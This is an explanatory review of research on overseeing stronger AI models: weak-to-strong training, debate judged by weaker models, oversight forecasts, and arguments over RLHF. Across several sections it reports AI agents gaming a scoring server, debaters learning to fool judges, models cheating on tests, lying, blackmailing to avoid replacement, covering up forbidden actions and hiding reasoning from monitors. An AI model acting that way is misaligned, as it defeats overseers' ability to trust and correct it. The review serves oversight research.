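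Training for too long can undo the benefit. In the reward modelling experiments by Burns and colleagues, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, derive the same pattern for small image networks. With plenty of data, the student corrects its supervisor's labels early on, but further training can make it less accurate. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against overfitting to weak labels, and says the supervisor needs to be well calibrated as well as accurate.

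The number of labels can have a similar effect. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a student in a simple linear model outperforms its teacher only with an intermediate number of labels, because with too many it can reproduce the teacher exactly. This is a reason for caution about the data laws for reward models, under which more comparisons always help a little.

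Researchers can't tell which case they are in from the weak labels alone. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) analyse students that learn linearly from several supervisors. Such a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest, so a less accurate supervisor can be the better teacher. They construct two situations that differ only in the unobserved correct answers. Training on the same supervisor reduces the squared error by 3 in one situation and increases it by 1 in the other. Researchers can tell the two apart with a modest number of correct labels, but not with any amount of unlabelled data.

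### Unfamiliar data

Most experiments train the supervisor and the student on similar data. Raters of a new model would have to judge answers unlike those they learned from, and in experiments with such shifts, the student often fails to recover the performance lost by training on weak labels.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained supervisors on ordinary photographs and had them label images corrupted in 19 different ways. For 11 of the 19, the student did worse than its supervisor. Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors and adjusts the weight of each during training. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor without seeing any correct labels. Li and Cai's result implies that no such method can be reliable in every case, but the approach may often work in practice.

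*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies training data with misleading patterns. For example, photographs usually show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model may learn to recognise the background instead of the animal. In the paper's theory, a student given enough labels always improves on its supervisor if unusual backgrounds are equally common in both models' training data. If they are more common in one model's data than in the other's, the student can fail to improve even with unlimited labels. In experiments with image data, retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about helped considerably.

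The reward models that Le and colleagues tested also did worse on unfamiliar preference datasets. After plain fine-tuning, students were 6.4 points below the ceiling on average, compared with 1.0 on familiar data. Weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 of the 6.4 points. Students trained on correct labels had most of the same shortfall, so better raters would not have eliminated it. Penalising students for moving far from their pre-trained representations reduced the shortfall to 5.5 points.

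### AI agents looking for better methods

In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents search for better training methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared results. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. On a dataset of chat preferences, two researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

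This is a large improvement on a task where recovery had been poor, but the agents had help that developers of a superhuman model would lack. A server held the correct labels and scored unlimited attempts. Some agents abused it by trying many random seeds and keeping the luckiest, and some by changing one prediction at a time to work out the correct label from the change in score. On coding problems, agents bypassed the supervisor entirely and ran the programs to see which were right. Anthropic's summary of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), states that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

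Many of the successful methods extended the idea behind the confidence loss. One estimated how likely each weak label was to be wrong, combined the label with the student's own prediction, retrained the student on the result and repeated the process. It reached a PGR of 0.78. Another trained the student only on the half of the labels that best fitted its internal representation of the questions, and reached 0.75.

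The team then tried two of the best methods on tasks the agents had not used in their search. The top method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. It relied heavily on the student's initial predictions, which were much less accurate on code.

Neither result shows that the methods work on much larger models, so the team also tried one on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as the one that had reached 0.78. The base model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they asked for those preferences too crudely, by having the model choose A or B without reasoning. They had not yet tried letting it reason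 first.

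## Weak judges of stronger models: accuracy as the capability gap widens

Unlike the supervisors in the weak-to-strong experiments, raters in preference training read the model's answers, so a stronger model might persuade them that a wrong answer is correct. Researchers study this by having a person or a weaker model judge stronger models' arguments on questions with known answers. Judges usually do better when two models argue against each other than when one argues alone, but the benefit shrinks, and sometimes disappears, when the judge is less capable than the models, not just less informed. In the most explicit attempt to extrapolate to a large capability gap, debate has an estimated success rate of 51.7%.

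### Debate and consultancy

In debate, two models, often copies of the same one, argue for different answers, and a judge reads the transcript and picks one. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so that a judge could identify the honest side even without being able to answer the question alone.

In consultancy, one model argues for one answer, and the judge can usually ask it questions. Researchers normally assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) describes this as a worst case of RLHF, in which human feedback doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Real assistants are right more than half the time on most questions,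 which makes consultancy an easy baseline for debate to beat. The judge's unaided answers are a harder baseline.

### Stories the judge cannot read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) created an information gap between the debaters and the judge. The debaters could read a science fiction story from the QuALITY dataset, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. Software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story. Debates lasted three rounds, and in each round GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts and submitted the most persuasive one.

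| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

For comparison, a model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, for example by changing the number of drafts. More persuasive debaters made model judges more accurate, because the added persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending right answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones. The consultancy result resembles Wen and colleagues' finding that people approved more wrong answers from a lone model after training had rewarded it for approval.

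People were also fairly good at knowing when to trust their verdicts. In debates without questions from the judge, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions and got 94% of those right. When they chose the wrong side, the honest debater had most often argued weakly, usually by picking poor quotations, a problem that better debaters could fix.

But the judges could rely on verified quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could have invented a different story, and the judge couldn't have known. Khan and colleagues point out that stronger models may also know things that no document can easily confirm.

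### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues tested whether these results held for other kinds of gap. They used nine sets of two-answer questions. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. Five were "closed", meaning the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These five covered mathematics, logic, science and common misconceptions. One set included images. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and four models judged.

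Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. The table compares it with the judge's unaided answers.

| Judge, from weakest to strongest | Article hidden from judge | Closed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

On closed questions, debate helped only judges of middling ability, if it helped any. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5 gained nothing from arguments it could have made itself. Four judges are too few to show how the benefit varies with judge ability, especially since GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were about equally able. Still, the pattern is a reason not to assume that a method that helps at a small capability gap will keep helping as the gap widens.

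The errors also had a different cause. The researchers read 12 debates about logic problems in which Gemini Pro 1.5 had picked the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the opponent's argument. Future models will presumably be better debaters, which should help with mistakes like those in the story experiment but won't make a human judge any better at logic. Consistent with this, stronger debaters raised judges' accuracy only slightly, and mostly on the questions with hidden articles.

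Kenton and colleagues also tested a setup closer to how an assistant works, in which the model chose which answer to argue for. On closed questions, it chose correctly 84% of the time. Judges who saw only this model's arguments were about equally convinced whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, judges caught many more of the model's wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones.

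Because of this tradeoff, average accuracy may understate how much debate helps safety. If a model is right 84% of the time, rejecting an additional 1% of its right answers lowers accuracy about as much as catching an additional 5% of its wrong answers raises it. Debate can therefore lower the false positive rate considerably while overall accuracy stays the same or falls.

### Debate as a source of reward labels

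Preference training requires judging an answer the model has produced, rather than choosing between two prepared options. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this kind of judgment on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A model solved the problem and argued for its solution, a second copy of the model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, there was no critic.

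The verdicts were scored using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge handles right and wrong solutions. A judge who approves everything therefore scores badly even if most solutions are right.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | +1.4, not significant |
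| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2, not significant |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% and 13% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% and 29% | +15.7 points |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points. In the three pairs that benefited, the false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and judges did not reject noticeably more correct solutions. This tradeoff was better than in the 2024 experiments, perhaps because the critic could agree with the solution.

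The gap in solving ability does not explain which pairs benefited from debate, since the first two pairs have almost the same gap, about 9 points, but very different results. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and in 16% to 31% with one. The researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

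If this is right, a wider capability gap makes the critic more likely to be better than the judge at spotting errors, but also makes the critic's claims harder for the judge to check. A person overseeing a superhuman model would have an excellent critic but might only be able to summarise its criticisms.

Further rounds of argument barely changed the verdicts. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so this form of debate works much like the single-critic assistance in the sandwiching experiments.

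### Advisers who settle the question themselves

Another approach is to make the judge's task easier. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models that disagree look for the crux, the specific claim their disagreement depends on. After each exchange, each model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge then reads the discussion.

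The researchers used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two models had initially been right. Judges scored 19.6% unaided, 49.2% after debate and 62.1% after disagreement resolution. They scored 57.0% when each model made its case separately, so on these questions judges did worse after debate than when the models didn't interact.

The improvement over debate did not come from better judging. The two models ended up agreeing at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted 605 of their 607 shared answers. The published accuracies imply that more than 200 of those answers were wrong, a false positive rate of about 99%. The judge approved nearly all the answers, but only a little over 60% were correct. This gap is larger than it would be on ordinary questions because the researchers had selected disputed ones, but it shows that a judge's final accuracy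 is a poor measure of its ability to catch errors.

Always following the better of the two models would have given 64.6%, slightly more than the full procedure. The weakest judge benefited most from the procedure, scoring 6.3 points higher than with debate, while two stronger judges did about 3 to 4 points better with debate. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers reason in good faith. If both advisers shared an error, or had learned to defend one, this judge would almost always accept it.

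### Turning results into ratings

None of these experiments gives a rate of change that could be extended to larger gaps. Engels and colleagues try to supply one by treating oversight as a game between an overseer and the model it oversees. They use Elo ratings. If the overseer has a rating of A and the overseen model a rating of B, then the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

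An overseer wins 50% of the time when the two ratings are equal and 76% of the time when its rating is 200 points higher. The researchers had many models play each other and found the ratings that best matched the results. Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as the model being overseen.

These ratings measure skill at one task. To make a forecast, the researchers also need to know how that skill depends on general ability, for which they use Chatbot Arena ratings. They propose a curve with three parts. Below some level of general ability, g₁, a model can't do the task at all, so small improvements make no difference. Between g₁ and a higher level, g₂, its task rating rises in a straight line:

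task rating = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

Here g is general ability, E₁ is the rating of a model that can't do the task, and the slope α is the number of task points gained per point of general ability. Above g₂, the model has mastered the task and the curve is flat again.

A counting game illustrates the curve. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 16 can force a win, because any reply leaves 21 within reach. The same reasoning makes 11, 6 and 1 winning totals. Engels and colleagues had language models write programs to play the game. The weakest models wrote about equally poor programs. Skill then rose with general ability and levelled off once models found the winning strategy. The curve fit weaker models less well.

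In the debate game, the judge is the overseer and wins by picking the correct side. More capable models were better judges on three of four sets of questions, while debaters' ratings hardly changed with ability. The researchers expected the debaters' result, since extra skill helps both sides of a debate. Taken alone, these findings are encouraging because they suggest that a judge's success depends mainly on its own ability rather than on how far ahead the debaters are.

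The forecast from the fitted lines is less encouraging, with a 51.7% chance of successful oversight through debate at a general gap of 400 points and a lower chance for stronger systems. A judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time, so the estimated benefit of debate is 1.7 percentage points. Unlike the raw accuracy figures above, this forecast assumes the best number of intermediate overseers.

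### When intermediate overseers help

People could oversee a slightly stronger model and then use it to oversee the next, as with bootstrapping in the weak-to-strong experiments. Engels and colleagues work out when this approach helps, assuming that oversight fails if any step fails.

Let G be the difference in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, and let D be the final model's task rating minus the first overseer's. If both slopes are 1, n equal steps succeed with probability

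[1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400)]^(−n)

The exponent is −n because all n steps have to succeed. The rest of the expression follows from the smaller gap at each step. With G = 400 and two steps, each overseer faces a model only 200 points ahead in general ability, so the rating difference at each step is 200 points more favourable to the overseer than if a single step covered the whole gap.

| Final model's task rating relative to the first overseer's | Steps | Rating difference at each step | Success at each step | Overall success |
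|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 below | 1 | −300 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 300 below | 2 | −500 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 300 above | 1 | +300 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 300 above | 2 | +100 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

When the overseer has the advantage, an intermediate step cuts the risk of failure from 15% to 10%. When the final model has the advantage, the intermediate step more than doubles the chance of success at each stage, but succeeding at both stages is still less likely than succeeding once at the harder task. For this general gap, the formula gives a break-even point at a task rating about 226 above the overseer's, where direct oversight succeeds about 21% of the time.

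Adding steps doesn't help indefinitely. In the favourable case, a third step slightly lowers the chance of success, from 0.896 to 0.893. Intermediate overseers can therefore improve a method that already works reasonably well, but they can't fix one that usually fails.

The calculation also treats the steps as independent and assumes that a model that passes oversight becomes a trustworthy overseer. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that an error at one step could make errors at later steps more or less likely.

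### What the forecast rests on

The forecast's general gap of 400 points is larger than any gap in the data, where the models' arena ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points. The debate experiments used 13 models and 20 questions from each dataset, so a single pairing's success rate has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Combining many pairings reduces this error by a limited amount, because they all used the same few questions. On this evidence, an estimate of 51.7% is consistent with both guessing and a moderately useful level of oversight.

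The forecast also assumes that skill follows a straight line and never levels off. Engels and colleagues used a standard statistical criterion to decide whether each set of results needed flat sections, but left such sections out of the forecast. Their counting game shows that skill can level off. Oversight will be worse than forecast if judges reach their limit before debaters do, and better if debaters reach theirs first. We can't tell from the available models which will happen.

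The forecast is also hard to apply to people because no human judge has an Arena rating. Nobody can say which future model would be 400 points ahead of an expert in medicine or law. And a person's ability varies too much between subjects for one general rating to describe.

### Debaters that learn to win

The debaters in all of these experiments followed prompts and at most chose the best of several drafts. Training could teach them to exploit a particular judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a smaller model's verdicts as the only reward for correctness. The judge never changed, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

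When the model argued alone, it learned to persuade the judge without solving the problem. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts tracked correctness less closely. When a critic trained alongside it and earned reward for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, the reliability of the judge's verdicts changed little and the model's accuracy held near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the model that argued alone and 77.3% for one trained on the correct answers.

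The researchers also weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts then deteriorated much faster. Letting the first model answer the critic recovered most of the lost accuracy, although this extra round had made no difference with the stronger judge. Tests with prompted debaters can therefore miss both weaknesses that only training would expose and benefits of debate that appear only under training with a weak judge.

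Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict the players. A limit of up to 150 words worked here, but it could prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. The capability gap was also small, since the judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself and the model it judged started slightly below that level.

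### People in the judge's place

People did better than model judges with every format in the story experiment. A newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) by Carro, Mester and colleagues, suggests that people may also gain more from debate. Participants chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments, and the researchers hid no source from the judges. After a debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

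The debate group started below chance, so some of its improvement could have come from people merely becoming less sure of false beliefs. Its final score was only modestly better than guessing. But a single model arguing for one side produced no improvement.

Of the five leading models that judged the same statements from their own knowledge, only GPT-5.2 became significantly more accurate after debate, going from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite significant. These models already knew most of the answers, so they were poor stand-ins for people who didn't. Instructing the models to hold false beliefs did not solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 then started at 13.1% and fell to 8.1% after debate, perhaps because it was still following the instruction. It is therefore risky to apply rates measured with model judges to people, even when both start with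 the same wrong answer.

Groups of people did better than individuals. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Developers could therefore make human judgments somewhat more accurate without finding more capable people. However, neither this study nor the story experiment measured how people's accuracy changes as the debaters become stronger.

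## What defenders and critics of human feedback predict

Nobody has measured how people's error rates change as models get further ahead of them, so forecasts for superhuman models rest partly on argument. Several developers of preference training said early on that human rating alone would not be enough for superhuman models, so the dispute is not simply between developers who trust the method and safety researchers who don't. Most of the disagreement is about whether people could rate such models accurately with help from other AI systems.

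### What the developers expected

Paul Christiano, who began working on RLHF at OpenAI in 2017, saw it as a basic solution that researchers had to build before they could test anything better. He expected simple versions to run into difficulties and perhaps fail completely, because people struggle to evaluate the consequences of a model's actions. He valued RLHF partly because more ambitious methods, such as debate, use the same machinery.

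In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new research team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike wrote that people won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, so techniques such as RLHF "will not scale to superintelligence". They proposed using AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and studying how models extend what they learn from supervised tasks to tasks that nobody can supervise. The weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues were part of this programme. Situational Awareness' *Superalignment* says RLHF works very well on current systems, but compares people supervising superhuman agents to first graders supervising people with several doctorates.

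Leike had good reason to be pleased with RLHF on the models of the time. Training on about 50,000 comparisons raised the human preference scores of OpenAI's InstructGPT as much as making the model more than 100 times larger would have. But preference scores measure only approval, so they can't be used to measure the gap between approval and correctness.

In their 2023 catalogue, Casper and colleagues similarly separated RLHF's tractable problems from its fundamental ones. The fundamental problems include people's difficulty in judging hard tasks and the possibility that a policy behaves badly in new situations even if its training rewards were perfectly correct. Casper and colleagues identify problems that more careful rating won't solve, but they don't predict how fast any of them will grow.

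All of this implies that unaided raters will have a high false positive rate once models are much more capable than they are. None of these writers estimates how high the rate will be, or how large the capability gap must be to produce it.

### Is checking easier than producing?

People who are optimistic about assisted rating usually start from the claim that checking work is easier than producing it. If so, a person with an AI assistant should be able to judge another AI system that is about as capable as the assistant. Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, bases a training method called recursive reward modelling on this idea. People train models to help them evaluate answers, use the assisted verdicts to train stronger models, and repeat the process.

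He supports the claim with examples from mathematics, sport, shopping and hiring. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and customers can compare phones they couldn't build. His most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject papers, and on 94% for papers rated highly enough for special presentations.

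The 77% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. At that acceptance rate, 77% agreement means that each committee would reject 46% of the papers the other accepted. Committees can also agree and be wrong, since two that both like confident writing may both accept a confidently written paper whose claims are false.

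Leike himself lists exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a given one is genuine. A malicious AI system could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. Leike leaves open whether code is still easier to check than to write when the reviewer can't safely run it. He also expected models to learn to fool human raters at some point.

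John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disputes the general claim that checking a solution is easier than producing one in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). Much of the intuition for that claim comes from NP, a class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check. Wentworth points out that NP only includes problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops. This is easy to do, but no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will halt. A commenter gives the simpler example that multiplying two large primes is easy, but confirming that a given number is the product of two primes means factoring it.

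Another commenter answers that people don't have to accept arbitrary work. If a reviewer can't tell whether a program halts, they can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. Wentworth replies that this fails when an adversary is looking for work that fools the reviewer. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, another of Leike's proposals, argues that training has the same problem, because rewarding research that looks promising to a reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. The response was that nobody knows how large this problem is for alignment research.

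The two also disagree about how reliable checking has to be. Wentworth argues that reviewing papers and catching fraud seem easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. The commenter replies that delegating work to AI requires only a "meaningful probability of being caught." Both could be right, depending on how much damage a missed attempt does. A check that misses 90% of sabotage attempts will still catch at least one of 22 independent attempts about 90% of the time. That may be enough if the missed attempts do little damage and developers stop using the model once they catch it, but the same check offers very little protection against a single disastrous attempt.

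It may not be enough for training either. Suppose an approved answer earns a reward of 1, and raters approve 70% of honest attempts and 90% of deceptive ones. Deception then has the higher expected reward unless the penalty for getting caught is at least 2. A rater who only picks the better of two responses has no direct way to impose such a penalty.

The commenter also argues that flaws are easy to confirm once found. A programmer who would never have discovered a security hole can usually recognise it when an AI system points it out. A third participant objects that fixing reported flaws one by one never establishes that none remain. Wentworth adds that people would mostly fail to notice flaws that are hard to confirm, so not having seen such flaws is weak evidence that they are rare.

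The commenter suggests looking for such flaws in fields where the truth eventually comes out. In security, for example, an attacker can demonstrate a real hole even if the reviewer never understood the explanation. In the logic debates studied by Kenton and colleagues, the judge often picked the wrong answer even after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the opponent's argument. This is some evidence for Wentworth's view, although the judge was a model.

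In *My AI model delta compared to Christiano* (2024), Wentworth extends his argument to household goods, claiming that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find that it made his life worse in some way he hadn't noticed. For example, someone with a badly placed screen may get a sore neck hours later and not know why. Similarly, he expects people to miss important flaws in alignment research by AI because they don't know what to pay attention to.

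Several commenters think Wentworth's argument misses the point, because a chair can be hard to judge and still be easier to judge than to make. Some also reject his account of Christiano's views. Wentworth answers that a single hard-to-check property, such as strategic deception, is enough to block delegation if people's survival depends on it.

Neither Leike nor Wentworth estimates raters' error rate. If Leike is right, the false positive rate should stay manageable as models improve, provided raters get better assistance. Wentworth's view suggests that the average rate will be misleading, because raters might catch most errors of familiar kinds but approve nearly all errors of a kind they don't know to look for. A useful experiment would therefore have to report the rate for each kind of error.

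The claim that checking is easier than producing doesn't by itself determine the false positive rate. If a proof takes 1,000 hours to produce and 100 hours to check, a rater with ten minutes may still have to guess.

### Will models learn the truth or the rater's beliefs?

Collecting more labels averages out raters' random mistakes but not their systematic ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, argued in 2022 that human raters make regular, predictable errors. A model that learned human feedback perfectly would therefore learn those errors, and maximising human approval would mean exploiting them.

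Ajeya Cotra, who proposed sandwiching, described in the same year how ordinary training could produce such a model. A model that understands its situation can work out which answers its raters will reward. Honest answers usually earn a high reward, but when the raters are mistaken, answers that match their beliefs earn more. Training would therefore favour predicting the raters' judgments over answering honestly, unless developers took specific steps to prevent this.

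"Eliciting Latent Knowledge", a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Mark Xu, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Latent knowledge is what a model has worked out but doesn't report. People watch the vault through cameras and train the system to answer questions about it, using cases where they know the answer. The system could do equally well on these cases by reporting what is really in the vault or by reporting what a person watching the cameras would believe. The two answers differ when a thief has fooled the cameras, and people can't label those cases correctly.

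If some training labels are wrong in predictable ways, a model that imitates the rater fits the labels better than an honest model does. In the invented example below, the questions are yes-or-no and both models know every answer. The raters are right on 95% of the training questions but only 40% of a harder set.

| Invented model | Training labels matched | Harder answers approved | Harder answers correct |
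|---|---|---|---|
| Reports what it knows | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Predicts the rater's verdict | 100% | 100% | 40% |

Raters approve every wrong answer from the model that predicts their verdicts, so its false positive rate is 100%. A developer who compared only approval would choose it. The pessimistic arguments point towards this limit, but they include no estimate of how well a real model could predict its raters, or how quickly the false positive rate would rise as its predictions improved.

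Leike discusses another example from the same debate, an AI system that designs a drug by predicting its effects on the body but can't explain how the drug works. People couldn't tell whether the drug was safe without testing it, and trials might miss side effects that take years to appear. His general answer is to reject work that a model can't support with evidence. For instance, if code relies on a number being prime and the model can't show that it is, the rater's assistant can point this out and the rater can reject the code. Leike accepts that this could waste a lot of good work.

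In effect, he would accept more false negatives to keep false positives low. Christiano has described the same choice using the example of an AI system that proposes a particle accelerator and justifies the design with physics nobody can follow. People can either approve a design they don't understand or give up many of the things the system could do for them.

Strictness creates another problem if the verdicts also serve as the reward. Rejecting correct answers that lack evidence teaches the model to supply evidence, and in the reading study by Wen and colleagues, some of the evidence that persuaded raters was invented. Leike's approach therefore depends on assistants that can distinguish real evidence from evidence that is merely convincing.

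Leike also doubted that latent knowledge was a large problem in practice. He had expected a bigger difference between the flaws that models could detect and those they would report, and his team struggled to demonstrate the problem cleanly in other tasks. The difference wasn't shrinking as models grew, however, which worried him. Later work has made the problem easier to demonstrate. For example, after RLHF, the shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues tested made claims that it could apparently still recognise as false.

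Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued the opposite in 2023. They said human values are simple enough for models to learn early in training, before the models become very capable. They also pointed out that developers can inspect and adjust everything inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%. This is one of the few numerical estimates in the debate, but it isn't a forecast of raters' errors, because a model could mislead people about many things without taking over.

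Pope had already replied to Yudkowsky in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, where he suggested that people avoid rewarding AI systems for bad actions. A commenter asked what would happen if somebody did reward them. Raters do this unintentionally whenever they approve a convincing wrong answer, so Pope's advice works only as far as people can recognise what they are rewarding.

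The experiments so far give each side some support. In the weak-to-strong experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors, as optimists expect. But the students barely outperformed the supervisor when the researchers made its judgments trivial to predict. OpenAI's o3 also sided with its grader more often later in training, as Cotra's argument suggests. A more direct test would use questions that a model answers correctly before preference training. If the model later switches to wrong answers that raters prefer, lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation.

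### Will failures be gradual and visible?

A commenter on *Sharp left turn discourse* argues that even if training teaches models to exploit their raters, developers might notice early and correct it. The title refers to the hypothesis that an AI system's abilities could suddenly extend to new areas while its good behaviour does not. The commenter expects capabilities to improve fairly smoothly, which would let developers learn from each generation of models what their training left out, but adds that AI systems improving themselves, especially without people involved, could undermine the argument.

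Leike, who now works at Anthropic, described how this process had gone in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Some of the first models to receive a lot of reinforcement learning behaved badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on tests of its code, o3 lied a lot, and most of these models would blackmail people to avoid being replaced. In 2025 he was worried enough to write an internal memo about it.

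Newer models then did much better in automated audits, in which one AI system tries to make the model misbehave and another judges the result. Adding some training data and rewards reduced one group of failures, including blackmail, to almost zero. Leike wrote that his memo hadn't aged well and that he had never been more optimistic about alignment.

This is evidence for gradual, correctable failure. However, auditors can count only the failures they recognise. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1,000 of a million tasks, and auditors can recognise 800 of the failures. If developers eliminate those 800, auditors will find no failures, although 200 remain. Leike calls the audits very imperfect. His team also examined the models' internal activity to check whether they behaved better only because they detected the tests, and concluded that this detection played a fairly minor role in the improvement.

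By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, sounded more worried. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This counts against the hope that models will learn honesty as one simple rule and apply it everywhere, and it means that good results in familiar tests may not carry over to other situations.

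Failures may also be getting harder to detect. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team fears that people who rely on a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as a result. The team is working on ways to monitor models' internal activity.

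The most pessimistic forecast is that a capable model will behave well only as long as people can correct it. Christiano considered this an open empirical question. He thought the existing arguments made such deception plausible but were too weak to justify 90% confidence in it rather than 50%.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version summarises him as arguing that nobody can test whether alignment techniques scale until models are smarter than people. The commenter replies that some classic predictions of disaster have already failed, since AI has taken years to pass through the human range of ability and doesn't always look like ruthless optimization.

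If the failure is gradual, the false positive rate would rise a little with each generation of models, whereas in a sudden failure it might stay flat for several generations and then rise sharply. Approval could stay high in both cases. None of these writers says how large a change they expect from one generation to the next.

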